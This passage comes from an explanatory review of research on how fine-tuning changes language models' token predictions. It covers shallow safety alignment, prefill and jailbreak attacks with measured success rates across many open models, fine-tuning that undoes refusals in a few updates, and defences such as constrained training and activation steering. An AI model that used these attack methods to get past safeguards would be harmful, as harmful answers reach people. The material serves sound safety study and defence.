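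Many of the changes looked minor. The tokens at positions that changed strongly included common function words, words related to reasoning and some pieces of equations. Numerals and mathematical operators, which look like the substance of a solution, were mostly at positions where the models hardly differed. Someone judging by eye could reasonably conclude that training had mainly changed the model's style.

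The swapping experiment worked as follows:

1. One model, the main writer, begins a solution.
2. At every position, software compares the two models' next-token distributions.
3. If the Jensen-Shannon divergence is above a threshold, the other model supplies the next token. The thresholds for these models lay between 0.03 and 0.1, on a scale that ends at about 0.69.
4. After a set number of such interventions, the main writer finishes the solution alone.

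The team ran this in both directions, with 32 solutions per problem. The table shows how many tokens had to change for the main writer to roughly match the other model's accuracy.

| Contest | Training | Main writer | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
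| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | below 4.5% |

The counts include only swaps that changed the token. In the first row, the trained model supplied about 75 tokens per solution, but about half of them matched the token the base model had sampled. On AIME 2025, 13 changed tokens raised the base model's score slightly above the SimpleRL model's. The team suggests that combining the two models may avoid some mistakes that training introduced.

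Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, and the first few had a measurable effect. This suggests that a few tokens in each solution matter, rather than a single decisive one. The swapped tokens may have looked interchangeable because readers compare words by their meaning in context. But a model's later predictions depend on the exact tokens before them, so two words with the same meaning can lead to different next steps.

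The Qwen team's companion paper, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that how much a stronger model's tokens help depends on where they go. When the team chose positions by a measure of how the models differed or how uncertain they were, replacing 5 to 30% of the tokens with the trained model's was enough to match its accuracy. With random positions, accuracy rose much more slowly.

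The most efficient measure needed only about 10%. It compares the two models' probabilities for the token that the base model has just sampled:

Δ_t = ln P_ft(o_t | x_t) − ln P_base(o_t | x_t)

A large negative value means that training made this token much less likely. KL divergence doesn't show whether a particular token became more or less likely, because it is computed over the whole distribution and doesn't depend on which token the base model samples.

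The invented answer about Australia's capital shows why the sign of Δ is useful. At its first position, the fine-tuned model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "The" 0.08, while the base model gave them 0.01 and 0.60. If the base model samples "The", Δ is about −2.0, and the token is a good candidate for replacement. If it samples "Sure", Δ is +4.5, and the token needs no replacement. KL divergence is large at this position whichever token the base model samples, so a rule based on it would intervene in both cases.

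All of these swaps were on competition maths. A program marks the final answer right or wrong, and one bad step can ruin a long solution, so small choices may matter more there than in a chat reply. The results are not evidence about safety or tool use, which need their own tests, such as putting the opening of a refusal into a base model's response or changing one argument in a tool call.

### Large shifts that change only the layout

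The maths results might suggest that researchers can find the important changes simply by looking for the largest shifts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried this on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One version answered a set of 1,000 real user prompts, and the researchers gave every position in its answers a score:

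score_t = KL_t / (H₁ + H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two models' next-token distributions, which measure how widely each model spreads its probability across tokens. Dividing by them gives higher scores to positions where each model concentrates its probability on a few tokens but the two models favour different ones. At the highest-scoring positions, each model generated 20 short continuations, and another language model checked the two sets for differences.

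Most of the differences were in formatting or minor wording. In one answer, one version put an equation between double dollar signs and the other used single ones. In a reply to a request for an anniversary message, one version used headings in all 20 continuations and the other used bold text in all 20. Kempf and colleagues suggest that token-level methods may have inherent difficulty finding broader differences in behaviour.

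That conclusion needs some caution, because these two versions may differ mostly in format. Methods that compared complete responses found mainly formatting differences too. For example, the newer version used tables in 13.9% of responses and the older one in 0.7%. Short continuations could also miss effects that appear later in an answer, and neither version is a base model. But the experiment shows that two models can disagree almost completely about a token when the choice affects only the layout.

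A large shift in token probabilities can also matter less than a small one. Suppose a fine-tuned model starts a list with a heading 99% of the time and with bold text 1% of the time, while the base model does the opposite. The KL divergence is about 4.5 nats. Suppose also that when a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the base model answers "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%, and the fine-tuned model reverses those figures. That divergence is only about 0.08 nats. The formatting shift is more than 50 times larger, but the shift in the medical answer could harm someone. The size of a shift therefore doesn't measure its importance, though it can help researchers decide which tokens to replace first, as it did in the maths experiments.

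The frequency of a difference is no better a measure of its importance. Kempf and colleagues also studied a Qwen model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, this time by comparing complete responses. Most visibly, the average response fell from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. A judge model detected a difference in brevity in 82.6% of new response pairs, but a difference in unethical or dangerous advice in only 3.4%. A summary of the most common changes would put length first and could easily leave out the dangerous advice.

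### When the style of a request changes the response

Style can also affect safety through the wording of the user's request. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, presented at ICLR 2026, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests from seven standard benchmarks. Many of these requests contain wording that affects only the form of the response, such as asking for a list. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove that wording and keep the harmful core, which gave them 2,134 pairs of the same request with and without the style wording.

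They then tried both versions on 36 fine-tuned models. The attack success rate was higher with the style wording in 32 of them, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002). The rate rose most in Mistral models, while in Gemma and Llama models it rose only slightly or fell.

Part of this result may have another explanation. Removing the style wording can leave a bare phrase, and a model may respond more vaguely to a phrase than to a clear instruction. But Xiao and colleagues found the same effect in a separate, controlled experiment with style wording they wrote themselves, so this explanation is less likely to account for the whole result.

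Two more results link the effect to fine-tuning. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the researchers counted how often two-word sequences from the style wording appeared in the instruction data. These sequences appeared more often for requests where the style wording had led to a harmful response. Models that had more attention on the style wording than on the harmful core also tended to show larger increases, though the correlation was moderate (0.456) and doesn't show what caused the increases.

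Xiao and colleagues found stronger evidence by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 harmless instructions with responses. In some sets every instruction asked for a list, and in others every one asked for a poem. All the sets made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The increase was especially sharp when the harmful request used the same style as the training set, and smaller when the researchers mixed in instructions without style wording. Whether the style wording came at the start or the end of an instruction made little difference.

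The researchers think the model learns to associate a familiar style with harmless requests. Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few safety examples in the same style as the training data. When Llama was fine-tuned on 10,000 poem instructions, its attack success rate on poem requests rose by 39 percentage points. The rate rose by 17 points when the training data included safety examples in a mixture of styles, and fell by about 1.5 points when it included 50 safety examples written as poem requests.

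In these experiments, training sets that taught little besides a format still changed which harmful requests the model would answer. This is evidence against the idea that learning a style is harmless. Xiao and colleagues build on the superficial alignment hypothesis and treat superficial learning as a source of risk. The experiments concern the style of the request, though, so they don't show which tokens in a response affect what the model does.

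### The best case for the style reading

The experiments that revealed the consequential tokens also provide the best evidence that fine-tuning changes only style. At the positions where the Qwen team's models strongly diverged, the trained model's first choice was usually a token that the base model already ranked highly. In about 30% of cases, both models had the same first choice. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of the trained model's first choices for DAPO, and almost none for SimpleRL, had a probability below 1% in the base model.

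The base model could therefore easily have sampled most of the swapped tokens. Training mostly changed which of several plausible tokens ranked first. In the three small examples in *The Direction of Ignorance*, the better token was also already in second or third place.

*Nudging* (2024) offers further support from general assistant tasks. A large base model writes most of the output, and a small fine-tuned model supplies the next words whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a threshold. The small model contributes only about 10% of the tokens. If a small model can provide the guidance, the large base model probably already had most of the necessary ability.

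Choices between plausible tokens still affect how reliably a model solves a problem, though, even when the right token is always among its likely options. Suppose a solution depends on five such choices, and the base model makes each of them correctly 30% of the time, independently. It would get all five right in about 1 attempt in 400. A model that makes each choice correctly 95% of the time would succeed in about 3 attempts out of 4.

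The finding also shows that a low share of shifted positions can hide most of the consequential changes. Most of the strongly divergent positions in the Qwen experiments would count as unshifted or marginal in Lin and colleagues' scheme, even though swapping tokens at such positions raised or destroyed a model's accuracy.

The remaining tokens, to which the base model gave a low probability, may have a disproportionate effect. DAPO promoted more of them than SimpleRL did and also raised accuracy more, although the two recipes differ in other ways. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, the Qwen team trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with DAPO but stopped it from sampling its least likely tokens during training. Excluding only the bottom 5% of probability substantially reduced performance.

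The defence is also weaker for supervised fine-tuning, the method behind the original superficial alignment hypothesis. The Qwen team fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. This caused a larger shift than DAPO throughout the response, and promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three and more tokens to which the base model had given very low probability. These were long reasoning examples, so a thousand chat answers might cause a smaller change. But the pattern of a few changes among already likely tokens comes from particular kinds of reinforcement learning and doesn't hold for fine-tuning in general.

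## Why does safety training act mostly on the first few tokens?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the opening of a refusal matters by writing it into the responses of two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training. They gave the models the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI dataset. GPT-4 graded each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

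The fine-tuned versions of these models nearly always refuse such requests with the same few opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the fine-tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers started the base models' responses with phrases like these and let the models write the rest. The table shows how often the resulting responses were harmful.

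| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models could already predict how a text usually continues after a refusal begins. "I apologize" was the least effective of the three openings, probably because an apology can lead to many things besides a refusal.

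Safety training could therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and illustrate it with an extreme case. The probability of a particular harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest of answer | request, first token)

If training lowers the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is still 1. The model would never give this answer on its own, but training would have done nothing to stop the answer once it had begun.

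To see whether real models resemble this case, the researchers had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests. They then computed the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and its base model at every position in those answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later for both Llama and Gemma. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, but Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar decline in Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 nats at the start to about 0.5 later on (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, 2025).

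### The same curve on two kinds of text

Lin and colleagues had found a similar decline in chat answers, but the two measurements follow different text.

| | Chat measurement | Safety measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000, four fifths of them ordinary | 330, all harmful |
| Writer of the answers | The fine-tuned model | A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Typical answer to a harmful request | A refusal | A harmful answer |

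At the first token of an answer to a harmful request, the two methods measure the same thing, because the context contains only the request. From the second token, the contexts differ, so a small shift means different things. In a refusal that the fine-tuned model wrote, it means that the base model could have finished the refusal. In a harmful answer, it means that the fine-tuned model predicts the harmful text much as the base model does, so safety training has had little effect there, which the chat measurement can't show.

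Both results suggest that the models' behaviour depends heavily on the preceding text. Both models tend to continue whichever response has been started, whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models continued harmful answers more than half the time once the supplied opening was long enough.

A low KL divergence does not establish this, though. Suppose that at each position in a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.01% chance of switching to a refusal and the fine-tuned model has a 1% chance. The KL divergence would be only about 0.04 nats, hardly visible on a chart that starts near 2. But over 100 tokens, the fine-tuned model would have a 63% chance of switching and the base model a 1% chance. To find out whether safety training works late in an answer, researchers have to let the model continue and see what it does.

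Bach and colleagues compared harmful and ordinary contexts within one study. At each position, they counted the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the fine-tuned model did. In the first three positions, there were about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in ordinary ones. From position 15 on, there were about 35 and 25. The models therefore differed more in harmful contexts than in ordinary ones, both early and late in the response. However, the base model was Llama 3.1 and the fine-tuned one was Llama 3, so some of the difference may not come from fine-tuning.

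### Undoing safety training in six steps

If safety depends mainly on a response's first few tokens, further training should be able to remove it by changing those tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, using 64 examples per weight update. The attack success rate on the HEx-PHI requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

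Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers changed its predictions most at the first few tokens. The model had learned to open with a refusal, so it predicted the opening tokens of these answers worst. Those tokens had the highest loss and produced the largest gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. After a few updates, the KL divergence from the original chat model was much larger at the start of a response than later.

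This shows where the model changed, but not which changes made it harmful. To test that, the researchers limited how far training could move the model at chosen positions. They multiplied the gradient for each token by a weight:

w_t = 2σ(−β_t · ln [P_new(y_t | x, y_<t) / P_original(y_t | x, y_<t)])

Here y_t is the training example's token at position t, x is the request, y_<t is the earlier part of the answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model gives the token a higher probability than the original did. A larger β_t makes it shrink faster. When the token is about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the original model, its weight is 0.95 with β_t = 0.1 and 0.24 with β_t = 2.

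The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, and compared this with using the same value for every token. They also fine-tuned the model on ordinary maths problems to check that it could still learn.

| Constraint | Attack success after harmful training | Maths accuracy after maths training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Weak everywhere (β = 0.1) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
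| Stronger on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Strong everywhere (β = 2) | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Protecting the first five tokens preserved most of the model's refusals, even though training could change the rest of the response almost freely. The method also needed a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten updates. Without this warm-up, the attack success rate was 29.1%. The warm-up did not protect the model by itself, since ordinary fine-tuning with it still gave an attack success rate of 89.4%.

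In this test, the model wrote its own openings. If it still opened with a refusal, the test would usually have missed any harmful changes to its later predictions. The result is good evidence that the opening determines whether the model refuses, but it doesn't show that the later predictions remained safe.

Training on harmless data can cause a milder version of the same problem. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, and training it to write database queries instead raised the rate to 15.4%. In both cases, most of the rise happened within ten updates. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model's polite openings are part of the cause. The chat model is very likely to open an ordinary answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients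 at the first few tokens, which may also disrupt the model's refusal openings.

The warm-up results support this hypothesis. When the learning rate rose gradually, so that the earliest updates were small, the attack success rate was only 3.8% after training on the summaries and 3.3% after training on the queries. The model learned both tasks about as well as before.

### Why later tokens may produce little learning

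Qi and colleagues attribute this focus on the first few tokens to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example responses, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no training in stopping one.

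This explains why harmful answers get little attention in training. But the example refusals are often long, and the training objective covers every token in them, so one might still expect training to change the later part of a refusal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for why it doesn't:

1. The base model gives the opening of a refusal a low probability, so the first few tokens of an example produce large gradients.
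2. Once the opening is in place, the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal with confidence.
3. Tokens that a model already predicts with confidence produce small gradients. Training therefore adjusts the weights mainly to make the opening more likely.
4. Those adjustments could still change later predictions, since the model uses the same weights at every position. But confident predictions also respond little to small changes in the weights, so they stay close to those of the base model.

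The second step depends on a property that Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of requests x and responses y if, for every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

P_base(y_{t+1} | x, y_1, …, y_t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

Once enough of a response has been written, the base model assigns nearly all the probability to a single next token at each step. The researchers assume that this holds for harmful answers as well as for refusals.

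The third and fourth steps rest on the softmax function, which turns the model's score for each token into a probability. Let p be the list of probabilities at position t, and let A_t be the table of how much each probability changes when each score changes. Lyu and colleagues prove that after position t_c,

‖A_t‖² < 2ε

The left-hand side is the sum of the squared entries in the table. The table equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of squares is at most the sum of the eigenvalues. That sum is 1 − Σp_i², which is at most 1 − (1 − ε)² and therefore less than 2ε. If the scores change with the weights at a rate of at most C, the probabilities change with the weights at a rate of less than C√(2ε).

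In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is now the probability the model gives that token. An opening token with a probability of 2% produces a gradient of size 0.98, while a later token with a probability of 99% produces one of size 0.01.

The measured probabilities are much lower than that. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but levelled off at around 0.5. They note that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where a sentence can continue in many ways, and say the result supports a "soft" version of their assumption.

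The gap matters a great deal for the mathematics because, with ε = 0.5, the softmax bound only guarantees a value below 1, which is true of any set of probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.5 still produces a signal of 0.5, about half the maximum. A refusal can contain hundreds of such tokens, and one that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long. The average could also come from a mixture of nearly certain tokens and tokens that the base model predicts badly, and the badly predicted tokens would still produce large gradients.

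Even if the model predicts each late token with near-certainty, the bound alone doesn't show that the opening tokens dominate, because the limit it places on the late tokens' total contribution grows with their number. For 300 late tokens, each predicted with 99% probability, that limit is about 43C, while five opening tokens can contribute at most about 7C. The late tokens' true contribution may be far smaller, since gradients from different tokens can cancel out.

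Lyu and colleagues also extend the argument from one update to many, but this requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of updates grows, which limits how far the weights can move overall. The theorem therefore fits short safety training better than the very large training runs of 2026. The mechanism is plausible and matches the rise in the base model's confidence, but the proof applies to text that is much more predictable than real refusals.

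### Other explanations

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a different reason for the same pattern. It analyses training that minimises the expected harm of whole responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let h_t be the expected harm of a response given its first t tokens. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm from position t is the average, over the possible earlier text, of

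Cov(h_t, ∇ ln P(y_t | x, y_<t))

This is the covariance between the expected harm after each possible next token and the direction the weights would have to move to make that token more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing about harm from that position.

In Young's analysis, the largest possible gradient at a token is proportional to the standard deviation of expected harm across the model's choices for that token. Suppose a model opens with agreement 70% of the time, which leads to an expected harm of 0.9, and with a refusal 30% of the time, which leads to 0.02. The standard deviation is about 0.40. Later in a harmful answer, the model chooses between two equally likely words that lead to expected harms of 0.95 and 0.93. The standard deviation there is 0.01, so the largest possible gradient would be about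 40 times smaller.

Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which no token affects how harmful the response is. Beyond it, the gradient is exactly zero, so shallow safety is the best solution to the training objective, and more data or better optimisation wouldn't change that. This conclusion assumes that the early tokens settle how harmful the response is, which wouldn't be true of a response that began harmfully and then stopped. Models rarely write such responses, but that is partly because they have had little training in doing so.

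The two theories differ on the later tokens of a refusal. After "I cannot help with that", a refusal might mention the law, an ethical concern or a source of help. In Lyu and colleagues' account, these tokens still produce a gradient because the base model can't predict for certain which option the training example contains. In Young's account, they produce none because the choice has almost no effect on harm. Each theory could be right about a different stage of training, since supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the exact words of an example, while reinforcement learning rewards only the quality of the result. If so, supervised safety training should change later tokens more than reinforcement learning does.

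Bach and colleagues give a third explanation, based on token position itself. The model's processing of an early token affects every later prediction, so the weights involved receive gradients from many parts of the response. Late tokens affect few predictions besides their own, and their signals pass through longer chains of computation. This may weaken late learning, but it can't be the main explanation. It would apply to every kind of fine-tuning, yet reasoning models differ from base models throughout long solutions, with no lasting decline in the difference after the opening.

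*ShallowDefend* (2026) offers better evidence that the important factor is where the decision falls. Its method trains the model to assess a conversation, write a token that commits it to a decision, and then reply. The KL divergence between the safety-trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply, rather than being highest at the first few tokens. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. This fits Young's account well, since training changed the model most around the point that settled the outcome, which in an ordinary refusal is the opening.

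The preference data may also contribute. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between a preferred response and a rejected one often lies mostly in the early tokens. A model that learns from such data to score responses could score them largely by how they begin. Later tokens would then have little influence on training, even where they affect how harmful the response is.

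### "I cannot" is a matter of style only by appearance

Starting the base Llama model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the share of harmful responses by 66.5 percentage points, without any change to the model's weights. Lin and colleagues classed words such as "cannot" and "sorry" as stylistic, which is reasonable going by appearance, but this opening strongly affects the rest of the output.

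The result supports one part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the base model could already write a refusal. But a refusal determines whether the model helps with a harmful request, so calling it "format" greatly understates its importance.

Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model most often favoured over the fine-tuned one in harmful contexts were mainly punctuation, formatting and common words, which look even less important. They then lowered the scores of base-favoured tokens as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote, in proportion to how much more the base model favoured them. When they started the model's response with four tokens of a compliant answer, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most ordinary benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points.

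The penalty applied to every token that the base model favoured, including rare ones that would not appear in a list of the most frequent. It also exaggerated whatever safety training had changed, so it could have turned even a weak tendency to refuse after the supplied opening into a strong one. We therefore can't conclude that punctuation makes a model unsafe.

That second possibility bears on Young's theory. Because a model uses the same weights at every position, Young expects safety training to cause some changes beyond the harm horizon, but only changes unrelated to harm, so exaggerating them should not produce refusals. However, the four supplied tokens may not have reached the horizon, so the experiment doesn't refute the theory. Young proposes a more direct test: measure both the KL divergence and the probability of a refusal at many positions in a harmful answer. If the models differ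 late in the answer but are equally unlikely to refuse there, the late difference has little to do with safety.

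## What happens when a harmful answer has already been started?

A prefill can test how far safety training reaches into a response. Researchers supply the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model write the rest. A model that learned to avoid harm at every point should recover from the harmful opening. A model that mainly learned how to open a refusal should continue the harmful answer, because the supplied text has replaced that opening.

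Qi and colleagues ran this test on their 330 harmful requests. For each request x and matching harmful answer y, they supplied the first k tokens of the answer and sampled the rest from the fine-tuned model:

continuation ~ P_ft( · | x, y₁, …, y_k)

The attack success rate was close to zero when no tokens were supplied, and rose quickly to over 50% as more were supplied. Qi and colleagues traced two other kinds of attack to the same weakness. Optimised jailbreaks add text to a request to make an agreeable opening more likely, and repeated sampling draws responses until one doesn't open with a refusal.

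The size of the effect varies greatly between models. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) supplied the first six tokens of the answer to nine open models and had another model judge the results. On AdvBench, the attack success rate ranged from 17.7% for Llama 2 13B to 95.4% for Mistral 7B.

Training can also reduce the effect without targeting it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 49.6% for five models with prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. After a different kind of safety training, which didn't use prefills, the average was 21.7%, and for three of the five models the rate was never above 5.5%.

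### Open models in 2026

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the research institute FAR.AI, is the largest study of prefills. It tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 clearly harmful requests, using five versions of each of 23 kinds of opening, for 115 attempts per request. An attempt counted as a success only if two judge models both rated the response as substantially helpful.

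For nearly all the recent models, at least one attempt succeeded on close to 100% of the requests. This measure is strict, because even if each attempt had only an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 90% of requests. But the most effective single kind of opening, with five tries, also succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four other models. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

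The simplest openings have become less effective, however. Across six recent models, starting the response with a general phrase of agreement led to a harmful answer on 19.6% of requests on average, compared with 47.1% when the phrase named the topic of the request.

### What happens inside the model

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied the activations of small models as they continued a prefill. The main experiments used four fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and Kwon checked the basic result on two larger ones. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, and the prefill was a short, general phrase of agreement. The table shows how often each model refused.

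| Model | Without prefill | With prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium, 14B | 100% | 15% |

Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations at the last token of a request to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the harmful requests that the model answered after the prefill scored an average of 0.975, while harmless requests scored 0.055. The model therefore complied even though it had information about the harm available.

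The prefill could not have changed this score. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of the request can't depend on the prefill, which comes later. The high score is evidence that the model represented these requests as harmful, but not that this representation withstood an attack.

Kwon then tried to restore the refusals by adding the probe's harm direction to the model's activations at different points in the response.

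| Where Kwon added the signal | Refusal rate with prefill |
|---|---|
| First half of the response | 42% |
| Whole response | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| One token at the start | 9% |

The signal restored many refusals when it covered the first half of the response and very few when it covered only the second half. The response here consisted of only the prefill and the next 18 tokens, so the first half was the prefill and about seven tokens after it. This experiment therefore does not test an answer that is already several sentences long.

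The harm signal had to be added to the prefill's own tokens to have much effect. When Kwon added it only to tokens that the model had generated, the refusal rate was at most 3%. Some of the effect came from simply disturbing the model. In a separate run over the whole response, the harm signal raised the refusal rate to 48%, while random signals of the same size raised it to 14% on average.

Kwon got better results with a richer signal, the average difference between the model's internal state when it refused and when it complied. Adding this difference early in the response raised the refusal rate to 74% on requests that weren't used to compute it, while adding a random signal had no effect. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

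### The same experiment on a base model

These results could have two causes. The prefill might disable a safety mechanism that fine-tuning had added, or the model might just continue the text it is given, as language models do. Kwon compared the two explanations using base models, which have no safety training to disable.

Attention is the part of the network through which one position draws information from earlier ones. For the first nine tokens after the prefill, Kwon blocked attention to the prefill. In a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. The table shows the share of responses with harmful content.

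| | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention blocked | 51% | 64% | 68% |
| Attention to the prefill blocked | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Same amount blocked elsewhere | 50% | 64% | 66% |

The base models depended on the opening about as much as the fine-tuned model did, which suggests that prefills work mainly because models continue the text they are given. Replies that began by agreeing to write a poem support this explanation. Given the same harmful requests, the fine-tuned model continued in the direction the opening had set, writing no harmful instructions but hardly ever refusing either.

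Safety training did leave the fine-tuned model with a weak tendency to refuse after the prefill, which appeared once the prefill had less influence. Blocking attention to the prefill raised the fine-tuned model's refusal rate from 3% to 24%, while the base model's output only got worse. As the harmful continuation became less probable, the fine-tuned model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal tokens as the base model did.

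Blocking attention removed only part of the prefill's influence. It couldn't affect the first generated token, which the model predicts directly from the end of the prefill, and most responses still did not become refusals. Kwon also looked for a separate safety mechanism in the MLP layers, which process each position on its own. The base model depended on the prefill there too, over the same early part of the response.

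The study has other limits. Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two small models. In the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals. Nearly all the harmful requests came from AdvBench. The probe's average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on unsafe requests from another dataset, so the probe had partly learned AdvBench's wording.

Kwon also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. This can greatly overstate an attack's success, because a response can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, Xue and colleagues got an attack success rate of 73.1% by counting responses without such phrases, but 22.9% with a judge model. This kind of error doesn't seem to explain Kwon's main result. In a check of 50 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 contained no refusal, and Kwon judged 45 of those to be coherent and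 harmful.

### Was safety only an opening style?

One reading of these results is that safety training taught the model only an opening style, so replacing the opening removes all the protection. Another is that the model still represents the request as harmful, but the text already in the response has more influence on what it writes next.

Kwon used a weaker prefill, a neutral opening that did not commit the model to helping, and Qwen2.5-1.5B then refused 41 requests and answered 29. The strength of the harm signal partly predicted whether it refused, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The request's length and number of alarming words predicted almost nothing. This is moderate evidence, from only 70 requests, that information about harm still affects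 a response after it has begun.

A simple sum shows how the same mechanism could lead to near-total compliance after a stronger prefill:

log-odds of refusing = strength of harm signal − pull of the opening

In this invented example, the harm signal is 4 for request A and 5 for request B. Real models don't calculate such a sum explicitly.

| Opening | Pull | Chance of refusing A | Chance of refusing B |
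|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98% | 99% |
| Weak | 4.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Strong | 9 | 1% | 2% |

The harm signal stays the same, but it makes a visible difference only with the weak prefill. So a model that almost always complies after a strong prefill may still be using information about harm.

Yang, Zhao and Li's *J-Anchor* (2026) tracked this information through the prefill itself, which Kwon's probe could not do because it was applied at the end of the request. They measured how strongly the model's activations pointed towards words of refusal, such as "cannot", and words for harm, such as "dangerous", and compared both signals with their average levels for harmless requests.

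Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level for harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level and remained detectable as the model continued. The refusal signal recovered more strongly when an attack failed. These results fit the second reading, although the harm signal weakens too.

The researchers also raised the refusal signal whenever it fell below a target, which they based on the model's state at the assistant header, just before the prefill. The tests included two small models from 2026, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, with Qwen's thinking mode off. Prefills had raised the attack success rate in these models from at most 5% to between 64% and 89%. The correction cut it to at most 0.6%, and the models refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

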